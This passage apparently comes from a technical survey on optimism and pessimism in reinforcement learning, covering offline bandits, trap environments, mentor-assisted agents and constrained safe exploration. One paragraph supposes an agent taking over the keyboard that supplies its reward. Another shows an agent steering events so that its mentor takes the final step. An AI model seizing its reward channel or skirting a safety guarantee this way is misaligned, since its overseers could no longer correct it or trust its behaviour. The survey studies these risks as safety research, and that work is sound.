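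These theorems don't contradict the coverage guarantees. Rashidinejad and colleagues take the worst case only over problems in which the data cover the best option to a given degree, and Jin and colleagues measure the loss relative to the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Xiao and colleagues also include problems in which the data barely cover the best option, and LCB does badly on those.

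How often such problems occur depends on who collected the data. In simulations with 100 options, LCB did best when the data concentrated on the best option or the tenth best, and UCB did best when the data mostly left out the good options. With two options, each rule did better on half of the randomly generated problems. As the number of options grew, LCB did better on nearly all of them. UCB does better only when the data cover the bad options thoroughly and skip the good ones. That is unlikely to happen by chance when there are many options, and even less likely when competent people made the decisions.

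### Two criteria that favour pessimism

Xiao and colleagues also defend LCB. They divide the loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value if you knew which option it was. On this weighted scale, LCB's worst case is within a factor of about √(log N) of the best possible, while the corresponding factors for UCB and the greedy rule can grow without limit. *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates UCB's failure with two options, one of which appears on average once in the dataset. In this example, UCB's expected loss doesn't shrink as the number of records for the better option grows.

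This defence is partly circular, because the weighting penalizes a rule less for poor results when the best option is poorly measured, which is exactly when LCB fails. It describes what pessimism is good at more than it shows that everyone should want it.

The other criterion changes the benchmark from the best option to the policy that produced the data. This is often the policy already in use, and an organization replacing it will want to avoid doing worse. Sentenac and colleagues call it the logging policy and bound each rule's worst-case loss against it for a single decision. In the running example, the logging policy picks A 100 times in 104 and B 4 times. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

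| Worst-case loss against | LCB | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| the best option | 1/√4 = 0.50 | 1/√4 = 0.50 |
| the logging policy | (√100 + √4)/104 = 0.12 | 1/√4 = 0.50 |

LCB does better in the second row because the logging policy rarely picks options with wide intervals, so those options add little to the loss. If each option had 52 trials, all four entries would be 0.14 and the advantage would disappear. This is the more persuasive of the two arguments for someone replacing a working system, since it doesn't depend on the old policy being good.

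Neither criterion settles the matter for a decision-maker who has reliable prior knowledge. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) starts from a probability distribution over the options' true values and seeks a policy with low regret at a chosen confidence level. In its example, one option has a known value and the rest have higher expected values but are uncertain. With a large penalty for uncertainty, LCB takes the known option and can do far worse than the greedy rule. In simulations, none of the many penalty sizes tried beat the greedy rule.

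A correct prior already discounts a single lucky trial, so choosing the option with the highest expected value introduces no selection bias. Without a trustworthy prior, the bias returns. Petrik and colleagues agree that LCB is the right rule for someone who wants the highest guaranteed reward and doesn't mind missing a better option.

### What the case assumes

The arguments so far are for an agent that chooses once and learns nothing afterwards. If the agent can keep acting, the earlier case for optimism applies again. For this setting, Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm that shifts between LCB and UCB once interaction starts.

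The guarantees also assume that the data come from the environment where the policy will act. Jin and colleagues allow the data collector to choose actions in any way, even adversarially, but the recorded state and action must capture everything that affects the outcome. Suppose doctors gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked very ill, but never recorded how ill they looked. The drug would look worse than it is, and more records would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

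An agent may also meet situations in deployment that the data don't represent. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, prove that a mildly pessimistic value estimate can then do worse than an extremely pessimistic one if only the extreme one respects the task's symmetry. For a robot arm that should reach equally well in every direction, uneven data can make the agent pessimistic about only some directions, and applying pessimism evenly then matters more than how much is applied.

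Sentenac and colleagues used real click records to simulate an advertising company and show how misleading logged data can be. An old model chose which ads to show, and six new models trained on the resulting clicks. On held-out records from the same log, all six looked better than the old model, with prediction errors of 0.57 to 0.58 against its 0.67. On a random sample of ads, like those the models would have to choose among when deployed, all six were worse, with errors of 0.64 to 1.06 against the old model's 0.39. The log contained only ads the old model had picked, so a longer log would have made the misleading scores more precise without correcting them.

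## The case for pessimism when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that can keep acting can correct for a misleading log by trying the options the log left out. But if one of those options leads into a trap, the agent learns this too late to use the information. The case for pessimism here holds even when the agent can collect more data, because making some observations does more harm than any later reward can make up for.

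### The trap dilemma

Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with a two-action example. In one possible environment, the first action leads to a reward of 0 forever ("hell") and the second to a reward of 1 forever ("heaven"). In the other, the outcomes are swapped. The agent cannot tell the environments apart before its first choice, so whichever action it picks, its regret after m steps is m in one of them. If it tosses a fair coin instead, its expected regret is m/2 in each, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both.

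Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement, and an agent in hell already satisfies it. But to meet it in every environment, an agent has to explore each trap, in case it contains a better reward than anything outside. Leike concludes that an agent facing traps either ends up in one or isn't asymptotically optimal, a formulation he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord.

The thesis also shows that the dilemma disappears in recoverable environments. Suppose an agent behaves as badly as possible for a while and then switches to the best policy. The environment is recoverable if the value the agent has lost by the time it switches shrinks toward zero the later it switches. In such an environment, asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret, given mild conditions on how the agent discounts future rewards. An environment with a true trap is not recoverable, and it also lacks the finite diameter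 that UCRL2 needs.

### The destruction-or-incapacitation theorem

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves a stronger form of the dilemma for agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate. For any given event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent loses access to it. An event stays accessible as long as the agent keeps meeting recognizable situations in which some fixed plan of k steps would bring the event about with probability at least ε.

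Suppose the event is the agent's own destruction. Then the agent either gets destroyed or reaches a point after which it never again has a recognizable opportunity to destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitation. A chess program can't destroy itself and is no less capable for it, but a person or an autopilot could lose every such opportunity only by losing most of its other abilities too.

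The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: no course of action there brings near-maximal reward forever. The proof then shows that the agent must try everything, again and again:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan a limited number of times, say five, and never again, although the situation that calls for it keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a rival environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth try, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
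3. The agent never makes the sixth try, so its experience is the same in both environments.
4. In the rival environment, the best policy is worth the maximum each time the situation recurs, while the agent's own policy stays below that by a fixed margin. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the starting point.

The agent tries every plan infinitely often, including the plan that has a chance ε of destroying it on each try. If ε is 1 per cent, the agent survives a hundred separate tries with probability 0.37 and a thousand with probability 0.00004.

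The theorem gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed, and an agent that explores very rarely could last a long time. The theorem also depends on the agent taking every computable environment seriously, including ones in which the sixth leap off a cliff leads to paradise. This makes it a good argument against the standard itself, because a sensible agent has to leave some such questions open. As a child, one of the three researchers behind the theorem wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

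### An agent that rationally stops exploring

A Bayesian agent leaves such questions open on its own. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, updates these probabilities as it learns, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The probability that it gives 1 from the first step is 1/4, and the probability that it never does is 1/2. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, and its values range from 0 to 1.

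Exploring is worthwhile at the start. With probability 1/4, the second action gives a reward immediately and the agent collects the full value of 1. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and is left with 0.45. The average is 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never exploring. If the agent instead tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stays with the first action from then on, with about a 1 per cent chance of giving up half the possible reward forever.

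This behaviour isn't asymptotically optimal, but it is reasonable given the agent's beliefs. Its weakness is that it depends on the prior. Leike's thesis constructs "dogmatic" priors that can keep a Bayesian agent from ever exploring, as long as its current behaviour earns more than some small amount. If the prior instead assigns too little risk to an untested action, the agent takes that action as soon as the expected gain outweighs the expected harm.

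The agent therefore needs another way to learn about options it shouldn't try. *Curiosity Killed* proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, and defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. When Mentee chooses for itself, it still maximizes expected reward.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the mentor and make the agent's own choices pessimistic. Their agent holds a collection of world-models. Each one gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on the entire history so far and the action taken. The agent also holds a collection of mentor-models, which are guesses at the mentor's policy. No model has to assume that states recur or that mistakes can be repaired. At every step the agent does the following:

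1. It updates the posterior, the probability of each world-model given everything it has observed. It updates the mentor-models only on actions that the mentor chose.
2. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the smallest top group whose probabilities add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
3. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that the policy has in any model of the group. It then selects the policy whose lowest value is highest, and this figure is the pessimistic value.
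4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and computes what that mentor would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive number, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Suppose there are three world-models with probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A familiar policy is worth 0.5 in all of them. A novel policy is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third. An agent that maximizes expected reward picks the novel policy, which has an expected value of 0.866. A pessimist with β = 0.95 also picks it, because the first two models have a combined probability of 0.97, so the agent ignores the third and the novel policy's worst-case value is 0.8. With β = 0.98, the agent considers all three models, the novel policy's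 worst-case value is 0, and the agent keeps to the familiar policy.

The agent is then more likely to defer the more the sampled mentor would earn. If the mentor would earn 0.7 and the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.1, half the difference of 0.2. If the mentor would earn only 0.52, the probability is 0.01.

### Three results about the pessimist

The first result is that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy is in the long run at least as valuable as the mentor's. The second is that the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero.

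The first result is weaker than it looks because it compares the agent and the mentor from the agent's current position. An agent in a trap satisfies it, just as it satisfies asymptotic optimality. Protection against traps has to come from the third result, which Cohen and Hutter call the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. For any event that has never happened, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time approaches 1 as β approaches 1, though the mentor may still do so.

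For every event, the proof uses a twin of the true world-model that is identical until the event first happens, after which its reward is 0 forever. Until then, no observation can distinguish the twin from the truth, so their probabilities stay in a fixed ratio c. If β is high enough, the twin always belongs to the top group. Any policy that would cause the event then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent either picks another policy or, if every policy has a value of 0, defers. The designer does not have to describe the event or even think of it.

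With w for the prior probability of the true world, the chance that the agent ever breaks this precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (c·w)

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the theorem requires β = 0.9999999 to hold the chance to 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that having the mentor take every action for a long initial period would raise the probability of the true world. That could remove most of the factor w, but not c, which depends on the event. A designer who can't describe a disaster therefore can't calculate how much pessimism it takes to prevent it, although the theorem guarantees that some β below 1 is high enough.

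All three results assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's policy from the start. The third also needs the collection of models to contain the twins, which limits it to events that a program can recognize with roughly the computing power the world-models use. Finding the best worst case over such a collection is far beyond any real computer, and Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when the collection is very simple. The first two results hold only in the limit and don't bound how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

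The agent also avoids harmless novelty. The reasoning that makes it avoid a first fatal operation also makes it avoid a first successful one, so it leaves many useful firsts to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter still expect it to do better than a person at many tasks, because people often overlook patterns that the evidence makes 99 per cent certain, and a 99 per cent pessimist can exploit those patterns. This informal argument is their main reason for preferring pessimism to plain imitation.

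A second informal argument is that pessimism may deter agents from seizing control of their own reward. Suppose a person types the reward into a keyboard. The agent's experience fits both a model in which the reward is whatever number arrives from the keyboard and a model in which the reward is the person's satisfaction. An agent that maximizes expected reward could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimist that keeps both models in its top group values this plan no higher than the satisfaction model does, which is presumably very little.

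### The last step and the steps before it

An example from Cohen and Hutter shows how much the exception for the mentor matters. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 0.75. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time, which increases its reward. But an observer might be trying to tell whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99 per cent sure of a bias. When the agent is in charge, the observer becomes that sure with probability 1.

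The precedent theorem still applies to that event, so for β close to 1 the agent is very unlikely to make the choice that finally convinces the observer. Together, the two results imply that the mentor will usually make that choice, by tossing a fair coin with no reason to think that anything depends on it. The guarantee covers only the last step, and the agent may have taken most of the steps before it.

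### When payoffs multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, account for irreparable harm in the agent's score, without Bayesian methods. At each step the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The score is the *product* of these payoffs, which is the agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps.

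Sublinear regret, the usual standard, is too lenient when mistakes cannot be undone. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but if each mistake carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, its chance of surviving all 100 is about 0.6 per cent. Plaut and colleagues therefore require that total regret, not just the average per step, goes to zero as the number of steps T grows. They define regret as the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

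The agent never observes payoffs, since in reality one sees whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer to other inputs. The *local generalization* assumption provides this. It says that using the mentor's action from a similar input lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some fixed number L.

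Even with this assumption, any algorithm that asks the mentor for help at a vanishing rate has regret approaching 1 in the worst case, which means near-certain catastrophe where the mentor would have been perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next.

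Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It never asks in at least nine tenths of the sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.000025, so the agent's probability of surviving all of them is about 0.00001.

The way out is to restrict how complicated the mentor can be. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, where mistakes are harmless. The conditions are technical (finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated), but they rule out a mentor whose answers follow no learnable pattern. Under them, a simple algorithm makes both the regret and the rate of asking go to zero:

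- It keeps a weight on each candidate policy in the class, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of candidates that disagree with the answers. This limits how often it errs.
- Before acting, it looks for an earlier input, close to the present one, where the mentor chose the same action. If there is none, it asks. This limits the cost of each error.

The two limits multiply, and the product shrinks as T grows.

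### Earning reward in an irreversible world

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to survive, and its actions don't shape the situations it meets as they would in a Markov decision process. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes both limits. Its agent collects reward, without resets, in an environment that may contain traps and infinitely many states. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, along the mentor's own path, minus the agent's total reward. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the regret is T − 1, so the measure now includes the reward an agent loses by falling into a trap.

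The proof builds the algorithm in stages. It starts with an ordinary learner that sees the right answer at every step, converts it into one that sees answers only when it asks, and then adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar states. The final stage leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that any algorithm that can avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour can't depend on them, so the earlier bound holds for every admissible payoff function at once. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving into particular sets of states. The bound then means that the agent reaches any given set of states about as often as the mentor does. Its reward regret is at most T + 1 times its catastrophe regret, so reward regret is sublinear if catastrophe regret goes to zero.

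How quickly the agent becomes self-sufficient depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out constants, the bound on the share of steps spent asking is T raised to the power −1/(2n + 2):

| Dimensions n | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | 43% |

With ten dimensions, the share would take 10⁴⁴ steps to fall to 1 per cent. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. They suggest giving the agent an initial dataset so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

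*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* gave a related guarantee in 2019 for much smaller problems, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Its mentor must never enter a trap and must have some minimum probability of choosing the best long-run action in every state. The agent draws one of its hypotheses at random and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it delegates to the mentor if, under some hypothesis it still considers possible, the mentor would never take that action. Multiplying the planning horizon by 10,000 multiplies the bound on delegations by only 10.

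This agent can also outperform its mentor. The mentor can pick the best action only one time in twenty and otherwise make safe but mediocre choices, because the agent needs it only to show which actions are safe and learns for itself which are best. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so they guarantee only that it performs nearly as well as the mentor.

### Does the mentor just move the problem?

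These results protect the agent only as well as the mentor protects itself. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent with no regret may do so too. Small risks also add up over long periods. A mentor with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a thousand steps, but only a 0.005 per cent chance of getting through a million. Plaut and colleagues accept this limitation in their 2024 paper, and say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

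The objection is weaker than it seems, because the heaven-and-hell example shows that no agent can reliably avoid irreversible mistakes without prior knowledge. Someone has to supply knowledge about which actions are safe, through a formal safety rule, a policy known to be safe, or a person to ask, and an error in any of these would be just as dangerous. Automatic backup policies replace the mentor with a controller that designers trust in advance, so the designers still have to supply this knowledge, but earlier.

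Asking a mentor for an action also demands less of the mentor than supervision does. The mentor only has to do something sensible, while a supervisor has to recognize when the agent is about to do something dangerous. Cohen and Hutter argue that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed one.

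The objection is stronger in the situations where the agent asks the mentor for help. The agent asks when its situation is unfamiliar, and if its own earlier choices led there, the situation may be unfamiliar to the mentor too. A surgeon who excels at operations they perform from the first incision may be less reliable when taking over from a machine halfway through. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by assuming that the mentor is safe in every state. Cohen and Hutter let the mentor act unsafely, but their theorem then doesn't cover what the mentor does. The 2025 results are a better answer because they limit how far the agent's path strays from the mentor's. But they assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy, and it is a separate question whether matching such a mentor is enough when the world changes.

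All of these models also assume that the mentor answers immediately, which is more realistic for a doctor reviewing scans than for a driver taking over at speed. The agent must also know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 algorithm relies on a perfect measure of how far the current state is from earlier ones, and they note that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem. If the detector classifies a new situation as familiar, the agent acts without asking, so even a flawless mentor cannot help.

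## Optimism about reward with pessimism about safety limits

An agent needs a mentor when a single mistake can be irreversible. Many safety limits are more like budgets. For example, a delivery robot may brush against furniture as long as it doesn't do so too often. With such limits, optimism and pessimism may not conflict if the agent applies them to different quantities. It is optimistic about reward, which gives it a reason to try new behaviour, and pessimistic about cost, so it tries only behaviour that would stay within the limit even if the cost were as high as the data allow.

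### One problem with two bounds

As before, C is the set of environments that are consistent with the data. Write V_r(π, M) and V_c(π, M) for the expected total reward and the expected total cost of policy π in environment M. Before each episode, the agent solves

maximize over π: the *largest* V_r(π, M) over all M in C

subject to: the *largest* V_c(π, M) over all M in C ≤ d

where d is the limit. The two lines may use different environments. A robot's route might earn the most if a corridor is empty and cost the most if it is crowded, and the agent takes the first figure for reward and the second for cost.

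Suppose an episode has 20 steps, the reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, and the expected cost per episode must not exceed 2. The agent has thoroughly tested a safe policy and a reckless policy but has barely tried a new one.

| Policy | Estimated reward | Highest plausible reward | Estimated cost | Highest plausible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Novel | 7 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
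| Reckless | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

An agent guided only by optimism would pick the novel policy, but only the safe policy meets the pessimistic limit by itself. Because the limit applies to the *expected* cost, the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode. If it runs the novel policy with probability 1/4 and the safe policy otherwise, the highest plausible expected cost is 5/4 + 3/4 = 2, which just meets the limit. In the bandit example at the start, the limit on harm kept the agent from testing option B. If that limit applied to the average over a coin toss, the agent could try B in about 8 rounds out of 100.

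Pessimism about cost therefore limits how often the agent uses the novel policy, but any episode in which the coin selects that policy still carries its full risk. This suits costs that add up over time, but it gives little protection if a single episode could lead into a trap.

### Why the plain combination can stall

Even with this ration, the agent in the example would not choose the novel policy. Mixing it with the safe policy has an optimistic reward of 11/4 + 3 = 5.75. Tossing a fair coin between the safe and the reckless policy also has an expected cost of 2, but earns 6. The agent therefore chooses the reckless mixture, learns nothing new from it, and chooses it again in the next episode. If the estimates for the novel policy are right, that policy alone would earn 7 at a cost of 1, so the agent loses at least 1 per episode for as long as it runs.

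The regret proof for UCB requires the best option to be among the candidates, but here the pessimistic limit has removed the best policy. A policy that only partly follows the best one can look worse than a familiar alternative.

A larger reward bonus solves this. Let c₀ be the expected cost of the safe policy and m = d − c₀ its slack, the room it leaves under the limit. Let w be the half-width of the best policy's intervals. The best policy really does meet the limit, so its highest plausible cost is at most d + 2w. The agent can therefore run it with probability at least

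q = m / (m + 2w)

and use the safe policy otherwise. If the best policy earns G more than the safe one, this dilution loses (1 − q)·G on average. Adding an extra bonus of a·w to the best policy's estimated reward raises the value of the mixture by q·a·w. Since (1 − q)/q = 2w/m, the extra bonus makes up for the loss when

a ≥ 2G / m

The agent doesn't know G, but G can't exceed the number of steps H, so 2H/m is always enough. Halving the slack m doubles the extra bonus.

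In the example, raising the bonus from 4 to 12 is enough. The optimistic reward of the novel policy becomes 19 and its mixture with the safe policy is worth 7.75, so the agent chooses that mixture over the reckless one. If the averages hold, 16 times as many trials of the novel policy narrow its half-width to 1. The policy's highest plausible cost is then 2, so the agent may run it in every episode.

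### OptPess-LP and DOPE

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use this argument in an algorithm named OptPess-LP. The designer supplies a policy known to be safe and its cost c₀. Before each episode, the agent

1. estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from its records, with a radius proportional to 1/√n after n visits;
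2. adds 1 + S·H radii to each cost estimate, where S is the number of states;
3. adds 1 + S·H + 4H(1 + S·H)/m radii to each reward estimate;
4. runs the known safe policy if the pessimistic cost of that policy is still at or above the midpoint between c₀ and d, and otherwise runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a pessimistic cost of at most d.

The factor 1 + S·H accounts for errors in the predicted next states. The bonus contains a 4 where the simple argument has a 2, because step 4 guarantees only half of the slack.

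With high probability, the expected cost of every policy the agent runs is within the limit. Leaving out logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with the number of episodes K, the regret is on the order of

(H³/m) · √(S³·A·K)

where A is the number of actions. Earlier algorithms that were optimistic about cost as well also had regret growing as √K, but their excess cost grew as √K too. Splitting the objective removes the excess cost and adds the factor 1/m.

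Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found that it stayed with the known safe policy for very long periods. They tested it on a simulated wireless base station that sends media packets to a device whose buffer holds 20. At each of ten steps, the agent chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, with probability 0.1. The agent has to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service in at most five steps on average. The known safe policy used the fast service only once on average.

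The delay follows from the formulas. With 21 states and 10 steps, the penalty on each cost estimate is 211 times the confidence radius. The agent may not leave the safe policy until the penalties fall to about 0.2 per step. At an error rate of 5 per cent, this takes more than 30 million visits to a typical state-action pair, and an episode provides at most one visit at each step.

DOPE keeps the pessimistic cost and the enlarged reward bonus, and adds optimism about the transitions, as in UCRL2. That optimism could make a dangerous policy look safe, so the cost penalty is large enough to cover the difference between the optimistic transition model and the real one. The agent first runs the known safe policy for a fixed number of episodes, on the order of S²·A·H⁴/m². DOPE's regret bound is (H³/m)·S·√(A·K), a factor of √S smaller than OptPess-LP's.

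In the streaming task, averaged over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP both stayed within the limit. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then slowed to √K growth, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly at the end. An algorithm that was optimistic about both reward and cost had the lowest regret but exceeded the limit by a wide margin. Bura and colleagues credit DOPE's advantage to its double optimism. But DOPE also uses narrower intervals based on the observed variance, under which next states that never occur add very little to the penalty, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

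### The need for a known safe policy with slack

All of these guarantees require the agent to be given a known safe policy at the start. In the first episode, the agent has no data, so the highest plausible cost of every other policy is above the limit d. The known policy's cost must also be strictly below d. If it were exactly d, the share q would be zero and the agent could never test a policy that might cost more.

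The slack also affects how fast the agent learns. Reducing it to a tenth makes DOPE's leading regret term 10 times larger and the initial period, when DOPE runs only the safe policy, 100 times longer. An organization whose current policy is very cautious is therefore in a better position than one whose policy already runs close to the limit.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, show how much of this price an agent can avoid. In their setting, rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Their starting point is an existing algorithm that computes a pessimistic cost u for its preferred policy and, if u is above d, runs the known safe policy with probability

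(u − d) / (u − c₀)

For the novel policy in the example, this is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 3/4, the same ration as before. Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, begins by looking for a *safer* policy. Write ρ for the largest slack that any policy has. Using this same mixing to stay within the limit, MA-OPS finds a policy with a slack of at least ρ/2 in roughly 1/(m·ρ) episodes, and then uses that policy as its new safe one. Its regret is on the order of

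√K/ρ + 1/(m·ρ)

Suppose the known policy has a slack m of 0.1, the largest possible slack ρ is 2, and the number of episodes K is a million. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, the older regret bound of √K/m gives 10,000 and the new one gives 505. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve on the new bound's dependence on these quantities by more than logarithmic factors. A small initial slack therefore adds only a modest, one-time amount of regret if the environment contains a safer policy, but the agent can't avoid the extra regret caused by a small ρ.

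OptPess-LP and DOPE require only a policy that is safe on average from the start of an episode. Wachi and colleagues list other methods that assume a known safe policy for every state, a much stronger assumption. Their method instead assumes a conservative policy, such as driving at a low constant speed, that limits how far the state can change in one step.

### Versions with learned world models

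For robots with cameras, *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) replaces the table of counts with a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Its agent, LAMBDA, samples several plausible versions of the network, simulates the policy in each, and uses the highest simulated reward and the highest simulated cost as its estimates.

They tested LAMBDA on six Safety-Gym tasks, in which simulated robots move towards goals or push objects while avoiding obstacles. In evaluations after one or two million training steps, LAMBDA was the only agent that kept to the cost limit in all six tasks, although it failed to learn one box-pushing task. The competing agents had trained for at least 10 million steps. A version of LAMBDA that averaged the simulations was less safe and earned less reward. But LAMBDA's costs during training were similar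 to those of the other methods, and As and colleagues left safety during training as an open question.

ActSafe, from As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, takes up that question. It changes the optimistic half of the problem, because looking for reward is a poor way to find out what is safe. Suppose a robot's best route runs beside a staircase, and the robot can certify the route only by first measuring how its wheels grip on a nearby floor where there is nothing to earn. An agent that pursues reward has no reason to go there. The enlarged bonus in OptPess-LP deals with this indirectly, since at small slack the bonus swamps the estimated reward and the agent mostly seeks uncertainty. ActSafe does it explicitly in two stages:

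- For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores reward and picks the policy that visits the most uncertain situations, among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.
- After that, it maximizes optimistic reward under the same pessimistic limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) had used a similar order for simpler problems with known, deterministic movements, including a simulated Mars rover. Its agent first expands the region it can certify as safe, then optimizes reward inside it. The agent can also stop expanding early to converge faster.

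ActSafe's safety theorem applies to a version that models the dynamics with a Gaussian process and starts from a set of safe policies. With high probability, every episode's policy meets the safety limit, and the agent ends up close to the best policy it can reach by expanding the safe set step by step, though better policies may exist that it can't reach this way. The bound on the length of the first stage grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

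On two small control tasks, a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the Gaussian-process version ran for ten episodes and incurred no cost. The same algorithm without pessimism incurred costs but reached a higher reward.

The neural version has no such theorem, and As and colleagues consider it impractical to guarantee safety with an untrained network. They therefore allow 200,000 warm-up steps, less than 5 per cent of the data, in which the agent can ignore the limit while it collects experience. After the warm-up, ActSafe had much lower safety costs than LAMBDA on Safety-Gym tasks and slightly lower rewards, over ten random seeds. On three harder tasks with rare rewards, it did far better than an agent that pursued reward directly, and exceeded the limit once.

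This is good evidence that pessimism reduces costs during learning, but the warm-up replaces the known safe policy. A real robot would need a supervised or padded space during the warm-up. The pessimism also fails if all the networks underestimate the same danger, because even their highest estimate is too low.

### When something else acts on the environment

So far, only the agent's actions and chance have determined what happens next. But a car merging into traffic also has to deal with drivers who react to it. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, model such influences as an adversary that chooses its own actions at every step. The agent has to collect as much reward as possible against the adversary that is worst for reward, while meeting the safety limit against the adversary that is worst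 for safety.

The adversary that is worst for reward may not be the one that is worst for safety. A driver who wants to delay the car might refuse to let it in, while one who wants a collision might speed up as it changes lanes. The standard method for constrained problems adds reward and safety into one weighted score, and the adversary that minimizes that score may be neither of these. Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a large penalty only when a policy falls short of the safety limit.

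The RHC-UCRL algorithm assigns optimism and pessimism differently from DOPE. When it selects the agent's policy, it assumes the worst adversary but uses favourable estimates of the dynamics for both reward and safety. It then selects the adversary's policy using unfavourable estimates. The average regret and average violation per episode both shrink to zero, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee safety in each episode. The regret bound also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it is uninformative for long episodes. In experiments, the agent met the safety limit for almost the entire run, while an earlier algorithm without a safety constraint did not.

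### The case for optimism about cost

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* argues that caution about cost during exploration can prevent an agent from finding a safe policy. Its test case is a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always costs 4. The agent's average cost over the worst 5 per cent of episodes must not exceed 5. With a 15 per cent chance of a guard, the short route costs 4.7 when averaged over all episodes, which would meet an ordinary limit of 5. But it costs 20 in the worst 5 per cent of episodes, so the agent should take the long route.

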